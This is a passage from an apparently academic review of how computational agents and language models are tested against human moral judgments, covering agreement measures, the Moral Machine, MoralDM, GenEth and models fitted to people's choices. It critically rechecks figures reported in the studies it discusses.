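In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues used all three distances to compare ways of getting a model to predict the spread of human ratings, including asking for its own rating 500 times and asking once for the share of people who would choose each rating. For GPT-3.5, asking for the shares reduced the total variation distance from 0.65 to 0.47 but increased the earth mover's distance from 1.43 to 1.61. The stated shares overlapped more with the human shares, but the part that didn't overlap must have been further from the human ratings on the scale.

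None of these distances shows whether an agent can predict which people give which answer.

### Matching feature weights and changes

In a factorial design such as the Moral Machine, researchers can calculate a feature's weight in both an agent's decisions and people's. The weight is the difference the feature makes to the chance of being spared. A decision-maker with a weight of 0.6 on humans over animals spares the humans about 80% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.9 spares them about 95%.

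Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that GPT-4 models mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger:

| Feature | Human weight | GPT-4 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller group | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| Gender | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Obeying the law | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passenger or pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.5 |
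| Physical fitness | 0.2 | −0.1 |

One summary of the disagreement is the average absolute difference, which is about 0.32 for these six features if the two highest weights are taken as 0.9. Gender and fitness count equally in this average because each differs by 0.3, but GPT-4 exaggerated the human preference on gender and slightly reversed it on fitness. The individual weights are therefore more informative than any single distance between them.

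Larger weights also don't necessarily mean that an agent gives the weighted features higher priority than people do. An agent that chose the majority answer in every dilemma would generally have larger weights than the public simply because its choices varied less. To tell whether the agent's priorities differ, a researcher should also compare the relative sizes of the weights, or fit a model that estimates randomness separately.

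A simpler way to test for matching changes is to give people and the agent two versions of the same case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with dilemmas where breaking a moral rule might be justified. They then made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with someone close, such as "your family". The measure for each case is:

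shift = probability of breaking the rule in the new version − probability in the original

People's average shifts were 8 percentage points for the explicit benefits, 11 for the vivid suffering and 12 for the close relationships. An agent could have the same average shifts but make them in the wrong cases. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also ranked the cases by the size of the human and model shifts, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ). This correlation doesn't show whether the shifts were the right size, so it is best to report it alongside the averages.

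OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the original cases, but its rank correlation for vivid suffering was 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50% of the original cases and had a rank correlation of 0.20. How often a model agrees with people's verdicts may therefore be a poor guide to whether its verdicts change as theirs do.

The human comparison provides fairly weak evidence because it used only 20 cases and 132 participants. With 20 cases, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Each participant saw only one version of each case. If a quarter of them saw each version, the measured shift in human judgments for a single case would have a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, as large as the average shifts. Even an agent that perfectly matched people's true shifts could therefore get a low rank correlation.

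### Checking a reported figure

Two numbers with similar names may not be comparable, even within one paper. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and language models judge 500 short cases from five areas of ethics. Each case had two possible verdicts, such as whether an excuse was reasonable or unreasonable. Three people judged each case, and their majority verdict served as the reference. (The paper is mainly about whether people and models give the same reasons.)

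| Comparison | Match | Reported kappa | Chance match implied by the kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with the human majority | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.22 |
| Pairs of people | 0.881 | 0.755 | 0.51 |

The last column comes from rearranging the kappa formula: chance match = (match − κ) / (1 − κ). The human figure uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges whose formula has the same form.

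With two fairly balanced answers, the expected chance match is about 0.5, which would make the best model's kappa (0.889 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.78. Unbalanced answers can't explain the higher figure. If the model and the majority agree on 88.9% of cases, their rates of giving a particular answer can differ by at most 11.1 percentage points. The chance match then can't be lower than 0.494, which still limits kappa to 0.78.

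The likely explanation is that Machidon and colleagues calculated chance agreement differently for the models and for people. For the models, they may have pooled the verdicts from all five areas and treated "morally wrong", "unreasonable", "option A" and so on as competing answers to one question. Chance agreement would then look rarer than it is, because a random guess could come from the wrong area. This is an inference from the published numbers; the paper does not state it. If it is right, a model that chose at random between the two valid answers in each case would get a kappa of about 0.36 instead of 0.

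The model's match figure of 0.889 and the human figure of 0.881 aren't comparable either, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between pairs of individuals. When three people choose between two answers, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If all three people gave a valid answer in every case, a pairwise match of 0.881 means they were unanimous in about 82% of cases. An individual would match the majority in all of those cases and in two-thirds of the rest, or about 94% overall.

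By that standard, the best model's 88.9% is below the human level. But the 94% is slightly inflated, because each person's own vote helps determine the majority. The model would match a randomly chosen person, rather than the majority, between 83% and 90% of the time, depending on whether its errors fell mostly on unanimous or split cases. People match one another 88% of the time, so these figures, which are again inferences, don't show whether the model agrees with people more or less than they agree among themselves.

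*Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, a study of perception rather than morality, used a fairer comparison. It correlated each of 20 people's ratings with the average of the other 19, and the model's ratings with the human average, so neither a person's ratings nor the model's were compared with an average that included them. The model often did at least as well as individuals, partly because an average is easier to predict than a person.

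### Choosing a measure

To test whether an agent gives the same verdicts as people, researchers should report both percentage match and kappa, or both mean absolute error and concordance if the answers are ratings. If people are divided, researchers should also report a distance between the distributions of answers. To test whether the agent's verdicts change as people's do, they should compare either feature weights or the shifts between paired cases, including how large the shifts are and where they occur. For both tests, they should calculate the human ceiling with the same measure they use for the agent.

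Cross-entropy on held-out cases can help researchers choose between competing models of human judgment, but no measure of agreement is enough to show that an agent reaches its verdicts the way people do.

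## Hand-built agents tested on published experiments

When people write an agent's rules by hand, they can see from the rules how it reaches its verdicts. This makes hand-built agents attractive as theories of moral judgment, but their designers often don't test them. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, surveyed the field and found no standard way to evaluate such agents. Nearly half of the papers they examined on agents with built-in principles reported no evaluation.

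Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) designed MoralDM to reproduce findings from psychology, then ran it on the dilemmas from the original experiments. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* describes this work.

### How MoralDM reaches a verdict

The paper's main example comes from Ritov and Baron's work on protected values. During a famine, a convoy of food trucks is on its way to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy.

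MoralDM can't process this story as written. A person first rewrites it in simplified English, and a language program then turns the sentences into logical statements with some human help. These statements describe two choices, giving the order or doing nothing, and the consequences of each. Dehghani and colleagues used this method because researchers who write the logic themselves may, even unintentionally, represent a story in whatever way makes their model succeed. The rewriting still leaves room for judgment. The simplified convoy story, for instance, omits a remark that airplanes can't be used.

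The program then checks the story against a stored list of protected values, which the paper calls sacred values. If it finds none, it chooses the option with the better outcome. If it finds one, such as human life, it compares the outcomes of the two options. When they are close, it chooses the option that does not violate the protected value. When they are far apart, it chooses the option with the better outcome.

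A second component looks for analogies between the new story and every solved case in memory, giving more weight to shared structure (what causes what) than to surface details. The convoy story resembles one in which moving road-safety funds could save 200 lives in one area but lose 50 in another. MoralDM had chosen not to move the funds, so the analogy favours leaving the convoy alone. The program accepts an analogy only if the similarity is high enough and the outcomes are close in both stories or distant in both. If several cases qualify, it takes the choice that most of them support.

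When the rules and the analogies give different answers, MoralDM uses the answer from the rules. When only one of them produces an answer, it uses that answer, and when neither does, it gives no verdict.

### The convoy case, worked through

Whether two outcomes are close depends on a number k between 0 and 1. Outcomes with utilities A and B are close if:

|A − B| ≤ k × the larger of |A| and |B|

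A higher k makes the program less sensitive to numbers. Its starting value is 1 − |a| / |b|, where a is the smaller utility in absolute size and b the larger. The program then adds a modifier, ε, if a protected value is at stake, and subtracts it otherwise:

ε = k / (1 − k) if k is below ½, and (1 − k) / k if it is ½ or more

The paper counts lives saved as positive and deaths as negative. Redirecting the convoy therefore has a utility of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing has a utility of −900. The two are equal in size, so k starts at 0.

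From this point, the printed formulas don't give the paper's result. With k = 0, ε should be 0, but the paper uses 1, which raises k to 1, and concludes that the outcomes are close. Even at k = 1, the limit is only 900, while the gap between 900 and −900 is 1,800. The rules would therefore treat the outcomes as distant and redirect the convoy, the opposite of the paper's verdict. The same problem arises whenever one utility is positive and the other negative, because the gap between them is always greater than the size of either one.

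Counting only the deaths would repair the example:

| | Lives saved minus deaths | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of redirecting the convoy | 900 | −100 |
| Utility of doing nothing | −900 | −1,000 |
| Starting k | 0 | 0.9 |
| Printed ε | 0 | 0.11 |
| Final k | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gap between the utilities | 1,800 | 900 |
| Largest gap that counts as close | 0 | 1,011 |
| Verdict | Redirect | Do nothing |

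The right-hand column gives the reported verdict, although k ends up slightly above its stated maximum. But the starting k always puts the gap exactly at the limit (here, 0.9 × 1,000 = 900), so adding any ε makes the outcomes close. Even if redirecting the convoy would kill one person and save a million, the outcomes would count as close and MoralDM would do nothing. Dehghani and colleagues wanted to model people who become less sensitive to numbers when a protected value is involved, but their formulas describe someone who ignores the numbers completely.

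MoralDM also adjusts k for the causal structure of a story, which could restore some sensitivity in other cases, but the paper gives no values for this adjustment and says it makes no difference to the convoy. In what seems to be a slip, the paper cites evidence that people attend more to outcomes when they redirect a threat than when they move a victim, but then describes the program as doing the reverse. The program may also have used different formulas from the printed ones, so anyone rebuilding it from the paper would have to guess at some details.

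### Three experiments

In the first experiment, MoralDM judged eight scenarios from two psychology studies, one of them Ritov and Baron's, and matched the participants' reported choice in all eight. The paper reports a p-value below 0.005, which fits a comparison with coin-flipping, since a coin would get all eight right with a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.004. The analogy component failed on three scenarios, once because its memory was still empty and twice because no stored case was similar enough, but the rules supplied the right answer each time.

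The second experiment used all 12 scenarios from Ritov and Baron. The full system matched people on 11, the rules alone on 8 and analogy alone on 11. The rules failed on a scenario about Israeli settlements, for example, because MoralDM had no rule that land could be a protected value for Israelis. MoralDM reached the right answer by analogy with cases such as one about a nature reserve. Adding the rules to analogy did not raise the score on these 12 scenarios, but analogy needs solved cases to start from.

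The language program failed to translate eight of the 12 scenarios, so the researchers wrote the logic for those by hand. This brought back the risk they had set out to reduce. The two sets of scenarios also overlap, so the results can't be combined into 19 matches out of 20.

The third experiment tested whether analogy improves with experience. The researchers built every possible library of one to seven scenarios from the eight solved in the first experiment, 254 in all. They tested the analogy component on the scenarios missing from each library. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer cases with no answer. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant.

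This is the closest the paper comes to a test on held-out cases, but the 1,016 test decisions from its 254 libraries are all about the same eight scenarios. The largest libraries hold seven cases and leave one scenario each to test, so together they produce only eight decisions. If the 25% refers to these libraries, analogy got two of the eight wrong.

### What eight matches out of eight are worth

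In all eight scenarios of the first experiment, people chose the option with the worse overall outcome, so the counting agent would score zero out of eight. A program that always picks the worse outcome would score eight out of eight, and make no errors in the third experiment, without using any information about protected values, causes or analogies.

Cohen's kappa is undefined here because people and MoralDM both choose the worse outcome every time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 100%, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

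Eight cases would be few even if they were more varied. If they were a random sample of similar dilemmas, the exact 95% confidence interval for MoralDM's true match rate would run from 63% to 100%. MoralDM would have to match 36 out of 36 cases to raise the lower limit above 90%. For the 11 matches out of 12 in the second experiment, the interval would run from about 62% to nearly 100%. The scenarios were not a random sample, so these intervals probably overstate how well MoralDM would do on other dilemmas.

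The test cases were not independent of MoralDM. Ritov and Baron's research helped inspire the rule that protected values make people prefer inaction, and their scenarios were then used to test it. During the first experiment, MoralDM's developers also added each correct decision to its memory, so the human answers determined which examples it could use later.

A better test would include cases where the model predicts that people will choose the better outcome. For example, redirecting the food in the convoy story could cost the first camp some tents instead of 100 lives. MoralDM should then redirect it, while the program that always picks the worse outcome should not. The switch case would be harder. It involves a death, so the protected value favours inaction, but 81% of people in the study by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues would act. To match them, MoralDM would have to rely on its adjustment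 for causal structure, which the paper specifies less fully than any other part of the model.

### Agreement with ethicists

MoralDM is meant to reproduce people's choices, including any mistaken ones. Designers who want an agent to be right often compare it with experts instead. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns ethical principles from cases judged by ethicists. The program represents each option as numbers showing how far it satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy.

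One set of cases concerns whether an automated car should take control from its driver. The preferred action is to leave the driver in control if they are speeding to a hospital with a passenger, but to take over if they are far over the limit for no apparent reason. The program used six such cases to derive a principle with several alternative conditions. One of them favours an action that keeps the car closer to the speed limit, provided it isn't much worse at preventing harm.

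Anderson and Anderson evaluated the program with what they call an ethical Turing test, which compares its answers with those of ethicists. Unlike in a standard Turing test, nobody has to guess whether a machine wrote an answer. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether to challenge a patient who refuses treatment. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (88%).

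The program sided with the majority of the five ethicists on every question, so its score of 88% is the highest that any agent giving one answer per question could have achieved. The remaining 12% comes from disagreement among the ethicists.

But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on any one, so six questions had two each. On those six, the four outside ethicists were evenly split, and a majority agreed with the program only because the project's ethicist was counted.

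About 60% of the questions were cases that the program had learned from. It was bound to give the answers it had learned, so agreement on these questions shows that other ethicists shared the judgments used in training. Only the other 40%, around 11 questions, tested whether the learned principles extend to new cases, and the 88% score covers both groups. Anderson and Anderson suggest that they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might well work, but it would also leave the ethicists less to judge for themselves.

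Agreement with experts also measures something different from MoralDM's tests. Ethicists and the public favour different policies on donor kidneys, for example, so an agent could always agree with ethicists and still often disagree with the public. Anderson and Anderson also deliberately limit which decisions machines should make. They argue that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree, which excludes many of the dilemmas that psychologists study.

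### Checking an agent against experts' rules

Experts can also write down the rules an agent should follow, so that researchers can compare its rules as well as its verdicts. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) propose this in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* for agents that choose actions according to the risk of harm. Their agents use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the patient's condition is severe" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

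In Dyoub and Lisi's example, a patient refuses medication and a care robot must accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The robot estimates the risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. Dyoub and Lisi first verify the rules by checking for gaps, contradictions, loops and redundancies. They then validate the rules against a reference model developed with domain experts. The comparison showed that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medication, and that there was no rule for trying again later when those consequences matter. They added the consequences and the missing rule.

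Next, they checked whether the revised rules gave the results that the experts expected. For a patient whose illness is severe to degree 0.9 and whose mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the experts expected "high risk" to be true to a degree above 0.7. The calculation multiplies the weaker input, 0.8, by the experts' confidence in the rule, 0.9, giving 0.72, which passes.

The second check concerned a moderately ill patient in good mental condition who faces moderate long-term consequences. The value for "try again later" should also have exceeded 0.7 but reached only 0.64, so Dyoub and Lisi concluded that the robot's model still contained errors. But the error may be in the reference model, whose rules and confidence values the robot was using by this stage. Reaching "try again later" takes two rules in succession, each with a confidence of 0.8. Even if every input were completely true,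 the experts' rules couldn't produce a value above 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the 0.7 the experts asked for. The printed calculation also leaves out the second multiplication, and including it lowers this patient's result to about 0.51.

This contradiction would have been much harder to find from a list of matching and mismatching verdicts. But the study compares the robot with one small reference model and two expected results, and it uses no data on how people judge such cases. Dyoub and Lisi say that a reference could also come from ordinary people or legal standards, and leave building such a reference to future work.

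### What a visible mechanism adds

Researchers who can see an agent's mechanism can work out what it would do in cases that nobody has run, such as the convoy that could save a million people. They can also learn more from its failures. When MoralDM's rules gave no answer on the settlement scenario, the researchers could trace this to a specific missing rule, whereas a wrong answer from an opaque system would only show another mismatch with human judgments.

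Neither advantage makes eight matches stronger evidence about people. The mechanism explains how MoralDM reached its verdicts, but people could have reached the same verdicts in many other ways. Its complexity makes this problem worse, because the designers could adjust the rules, the value of k and the threshold for accepting an analogy, and eight matches are too few to establish whether any of these settings is right. Separate research on how people compare situations gives the analogy component some support. It makes it more plausible that people use analogies in moral decisions, but doesn't establish that they used them in these eight cases.

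A mechanism can also be very detailed without anyone testing it. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, explain how moral decisions could arise in LIDA, a general model of human cognition. In their example, someone thinks of copying expensive software from work onto a home computer. One process proposes the idea, and another objects that it would be stealing. Each proposal starts a timer, and an objection stops it. If the timer runs out without an objection, the person acts on the proposal. The timer is shorter each time it restarts, so a decision becomes easier to reach.

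This account suggests testable predictions, for instance that people under time pressure will act on proposals to which they still have objections. But Wallach and colleagues report no comparison with human data. In a later version by Madl and Franklin (2015), a simulated agent feeding a patient hears a call and decides whether to finish first. Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine such systems in a bachelor's thesis, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, and found no reported evaluation of that version beyond the simulation itself. The LIDA-based model therefore appears never to have been tested against human judgments.

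The same review describes a more informative test, in which Bretz and Sun compared two models of trolley judgments built in Clarion, another general model of cognition. In the first, quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning about outcomes. The second rejects this division and derives judgments from a person's underlying motives. Bretz and Sun checked both models against people's permissibility ratings and response times. Hajdas reports that the first model reproduced the ratings only partly and failed on the impersonal dilemmas, while the second captured all the main patterns. Because the models' mechanisms are visible, this comparison gives some reason to prefer the second account to the first, which testing a single model could not have done.

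## Models fitted to people's choices

MoralDM's designers set its rules and thresholds by hand. A researcher can instead specify the form of a model and estimate its weights from people's choices. The researcher then tests whether the fitted model predicts choices that were not used to estimate the weights, and whether it predicts them better than rival models do.

### How fitting works

Suppose people become more willing to act as the net number of lives saved grows, but pushing the man off the footbridge carries a penalty:

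v = w × net lives saved − penalty

probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Fitting means finding the values of w and the penalty that make the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. Acting saves a net four lives in both the switch and footbridge cases, but 81% of people would act in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. A w of 0.36 and a penalty of 1.41 reproduce both figures. Two free weights can match almost any two percentages, so this fit does not show that the model is good.

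The loop case is more informative because the fit did not use it. The model predicts that 81% of people will act in this case if the penalty is for personal force, and 51% if it is for using a death as a means. The actual figure is 72%, so the personal-force version misses by 9 percentage points and the other by 21.

Researchers can test whether a model extends to new situations by holding out some dilemmas when they fit it, or to a new sample of people by holding out some participants.

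### Using a neural network to find missing principles

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted models to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simplest model, which they call utilitarian, gives each of the 20 types of character a value, adds up the values on each side, and turns the difference into a probability with the formula above. A "deontological" model uses only two penalties, one for a group that the car must swerve to save and one for a group that is crossing illegally. A hybrid model combines the values and the penalties and has 22 weights.

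They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 weights on the same information. The network can combine features in any way that helps prediction, so its accuracy roughly indicates how predictable people's behaviour is. They trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested its predictions on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
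| Hybrid with six added principles | 76.0% |
| Final version | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up people's actual answers to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an upper bound, and a generous one, because the lookup uses the same answers that it predicts. (The values matter a great deal. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, a preliminary study of a different subset, a model that valued every character equally, animals included, was right only 57.1% of the time.)

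The network's lead over the hybrid model showed that the hybrid was missing something, but not what. An obvious way to find out is to look for the dilemmas where the hybrid is furthest from people's answers. In a dataset this large, the biggest gaps are often errors in the data. The expected squared gap has two parts:

average (data − model)² = average (truth − model)² + noise variance

The largest error was on a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the people die, whereas the hybrid predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of respondents did so. Chance is very unlikely to produce such an outlier with 649 answers, so something probably went wrong in the data collection, and revising the model to fit this dilemma would have made it worse.

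Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the largest gaps between the hybrid and the network. This replaces the noise in the data with the network's error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The largest gaps came from dilemmas where a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one, 30% of people let the person die. The network predicted 27%. The hybrid predicted 70% because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal.

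Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that humans come before animals, whatever the signal or the car's path. Another group of gaps suggested a principle favouring the young over the old. These were two of the six comparisons built into the Moral Machine dilemmas, so the researchers added all six. In later rounds they treated pregnant women, doctors and criminals separately, divided the age comparison more finely, and let the principles interact with the crossing signal and the car's path. An automatic search that started with 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way combinations, produced a model slightly less accurate than the hybrid with six added principles.

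They describe the six additions as deontological, but one is a preference for saving the larger group, which is the only rule the counting agent follows. If adding a principle improves accuracy, that doesn't show the principle is deontological.

The final model matches the network, but a better network, or one with information about the respondents, might predict more of people's choices. The gain of 1.2 percentage points over the hybrid is more important than its size suggests, because some of it comes from dilemmas where the hybrid predicted the wrong majority choice.

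### Three predictions tested on new people

Agrawal and colleagues had found their principles by searching through the data, so they tested three of the resulting patterns in preregistered experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 people.

The first pattern appeared when participants chose between saving a dog and saving a man. They saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers call this dehumanisation, which seems too strong, since 63–78% of participants still chose the criminal over the dog.

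A simple model that adds up the value of each person can't explain the second pattern. When a boy was crossing illegally in the car's path and an old man was on the other side, 64% of Moral Machine respondents saved the boy. When each side also had an adult man, only 52% saved the boy's side, even though the extra man adds the same value to both sides. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking a rule they may not understand, but don't excuse the adult with them. In the new experiment, three of the four differences that Agrawal and colleagues predicted were significant, and so was one of the eight that they expected not to be. The column headings in the published table are probably swapped, because they imply the reverse effect and contradict both the text and the Moral Machine data.

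The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal, so nobody knew who was crossing legally. When the car was heading for a man and could hit a woman instead, 14% of participants saved the man. An average of 25% saved him across the legal and illegal versions, so people seemed to treat him almost as if he were breaking the law. They gave women in the same position the benefit of the doubt. The same happened with large people and athletes, and all eight predictions held.

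These experiments are better evidence than the model's accuracy, because each tested a specific prediction on new people. But they used pictures made with the Moral Machine's own design tool, so they don't show that the patterns extend beyond such dilemmas. The search for gaps in the simple model may become easier to automate. *Automated scientific minimization of regret for cognitive modeling* describes a system in which one AI model finds the gaps and another revises the simple model, though its test case was a non-moral choice task.

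### An agent with shifting attention

The models above calculate a value for each option in one step. In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2022) built an agent that simulates deliberation with a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory. At each moment the agent attends to one attribute of its options and compares each option with the average of the others.

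In an everyday example, a student rates three lunches for taste: salad 1, burrito 5 and vegetable pasta 2. While the student thinks about taste, each lunch's score changes by its rating minus the average of the other two, so the burrito gains 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points, the salad loses 2.5 and the pasta loses 1. When the student thinks about health, the salad gains. The scores accumulate until a fixed time runs out or one option reaches a threshold. Meanwhile, old scores fade and similar options lower each other's scores. Attention moves at random, with a set probability for each attribute, so the same student can choose differently on different days.

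Loreggia and colleagues applied this to an agent crossing a nine-by-nine grid. The agent can take the fastest route or avoid moves and squares that stand for ethical or safety violations. For comparison, 185 people chose among roads labelled with one number for speed and another for safety. Each survey covered nine of the 81 squares, and each square received about 21 answers.

The rival agent took a weighted average of the two attributes' choice probabilities. The attention-based agent was closer to people at every setting, and closest when it attended to speed 20% of the time and safety 80%, where its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human routes was 0.262. Identical routes would score 0, and the maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so a substantial difference remained. The researchers chose the best setting using the same human answers they scored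 it on, with no held-out test.

The attention-based agent outperformed the weighted-average agent, but this is weak evidence that people deliberate the way it does. The weighted-average agent picks at random from its averaged probabilities, so the attention-based agent may have done better only because it chose the better roads more consistently. A weighted-average agent with adjustable randomness would have been a fairer test. In another experiment, Loreggia and colleagues fitted attention-based models to 100 sets of choices generated by weighted averaging, and the average divergence was only 0.024. The attention-based model could therefore fit people's choices very well even if people used weighted averaging.

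To distinguish the two mechanisms, a researcher needs choices that one can produce and the other can't. Loreggia and colleagues describe a candidate:

| Option | Probability if only speed matters | Probability if only safety matters |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Compromise | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fast | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The averaging agent picks the compromise a third of the time, whatever weights it uses. The other two options share the remaining two-thirds, so at least one of them is chosen at least as often as the compromise. If people chose the compromise more often than either of the others, they could not be averaging this way.

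The formulas that Loreggia and colleagues print cannot explain such a preference, although they say their theory can. The compromise is exactly average on both attributes, so its score stays at zero, while one of the other options always scores above zero. The theory would need an addition such as random noise in the scores. A survey built around choices like this one would have been much more informative than an overall divergence.

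### When people may cut in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, studied a more familiar rule, waiting in line. They asked people whether it was acceptable to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, for reasons such as needing a new spoon or having a flight in 20 minutes. Participants answered yes or no for each scenario. They also rated how cutting would affect the person cutting and the people waiting, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line. Of the 407 participants, 301 passed an attention check.

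The model's first layer is the location and the reason for cutting, the second is the ratings, and the third is the verdict. For each of a person's ratings, the most accurate version finds the most common verdict among other people who gave a similar rating in the same scenario. It then predicts the person's verdict by taking roughly a majority vote of these verdicts, using the location to break ties.

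Awad and colleagues divided the data into five parts, fitted the model to four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three-layer preference model | 78.7% |
| XGBoost | 78.7% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% |

The paper compares its preference model with standard machine-learning methods run on their default settings. The model ties with XGBoost on accuracy, although the paper says that its model outperforms these methods. Based on the published answers, a baseline that always predicts each scenario's majority verdict would be right about 72% of the time. The two weakest methods did no better than that. The preference model was about seven points more accurate than this baseline, which suggests that a person's ratings do help predict their verdict.

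Awad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people work out the consequences, and what everyone could agree to, before deciding whether to break the rule. But the model would fit equally well if people first decided that cutting was fine and then rated its effects more favourably as a result. Asking for the ratings first made no significant difference to the verdicts, but this doesn't show which came first, because people could have formed a verdict before answering either set of questions.

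The held-out test also doesn't cover new reasons for cutting. The model stores separate information for each of the 25 scenarios, so it has none for a new reason. People can easily judge new reasons, and this is the ability the researchers set out to explain.

### Choices based on agreement

Contractualism, a third family of moral theories, holds that an act is permissible if the people it affects could reasonably agree to it. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes judge whether they may break a rule by imagining how a negotiation would end, which it calls virtual bargaining.

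In one example, two players who can't communicate must each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Players who imagined bargaining with each other would settle on A, because B gives the first player only 1. But A also has the larger total, 19 against 12, so players who only wanted the best overall outcome would choose it too. People's choice of A therefore doesn't show that they are imagining a bargain.

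Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2021), in *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*, designed a game in which the theories recommend different choices. One of ten lottery tickets wins real money. The first player starts with three tickets and the second with two, and the first player can distribute the other five only by destroying one of the second player's. Refusing respects the second player's property, as a deontologist might want. A first player who destroys the ticket can keep the five extra tickets, which is best for the first player; donate them, which gives the highest combined expected payoff; or split them, which leaves both players better off.

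Many participants split or kept the tickets, far fewer refused or donated, and most considered splitting the most acceptable option. Across three experiments with 2,764 participants, the researchers found more contractualist choices when they made the second player seem more clearly affected, and when they told participants to imagine the two players discussing what to do. In *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (2022), the same researchers reported five experiments with 3,636 participants and reached similar conclusions.

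These results count against purely consequentialist and purely deontological accounts, but someone who simply likes sharing would also split the tickets. Another experiment, summarised alongside Le Pargneux's review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, helps separate sharing from bargaining. Its 887 participants judged the best way to divide a fixed amount between two parties. When the parties were negotiating, participants favoured divisions that reflected each side's bargaining power. In a closely matched case about a donation, they favoured equality or helping the worse-off party. Neither a taste for equal shares nor bargaining alone explains both results.

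*An Experimental and Computational Analysis of Agreement-based Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple agreement-based computational model of choices with real payoffs. It reports that the model captures participants' behaviour, and concludes that the finer patterns require some process based on agreement. The strength of that conclusion depends on how badly models without agreement fit the same choices. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* tests the idea that people bargain mentally only when the stakes are high, and otherwise use simpler methods such as following a standard rule. If so, a model fitted only to high-stakes choices would exaggerate how often people bargain.

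### Reading the weights

It is tempting to treat a fitted weight as a measure of how much people care about something. In the final Moral Machine model, the weight for a dog is 0.333 and the weight for an old man is 0.271, which seems to mean that people value the dog more. But suppose the old man is in the car's path, the dog is on the other side, and there is no crossing signal. Several other weights then apply:

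| Component | Contribution to saving the old man |
|---|---|
| Old man's value | +0.271 |
| Dog's value | −0.333 |
| Having to swerve | −0.427 |
| Humans before animals | +1.034 |
| Humans in the car's path | +0.828 |
| Total | +1.373 |

A total of 1.373 gives the man an 80% chance of being saved, close to the 76% in the data. The dog's weight measures only the effect left after the model has applied the general preference for humans.

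Even that general preference has no definite weight. When humans face animals, the car is always heading for one or the other, and the model has a separate weight for each possibility. Together, these two weights can replace the general one. Setting the general weight to 0, raising the weight for humans in the car's path from 0.828 to 1.862, and lowering the weight for animals in the path from −0.207 to −1.241 would leave every prediction unchanged. The model would then appear to contain two principles about swerving instead of one principle that humans come first, and people's choices can't show which description is right. The data do support the combined effect, a strong tendency to save humans over animals.

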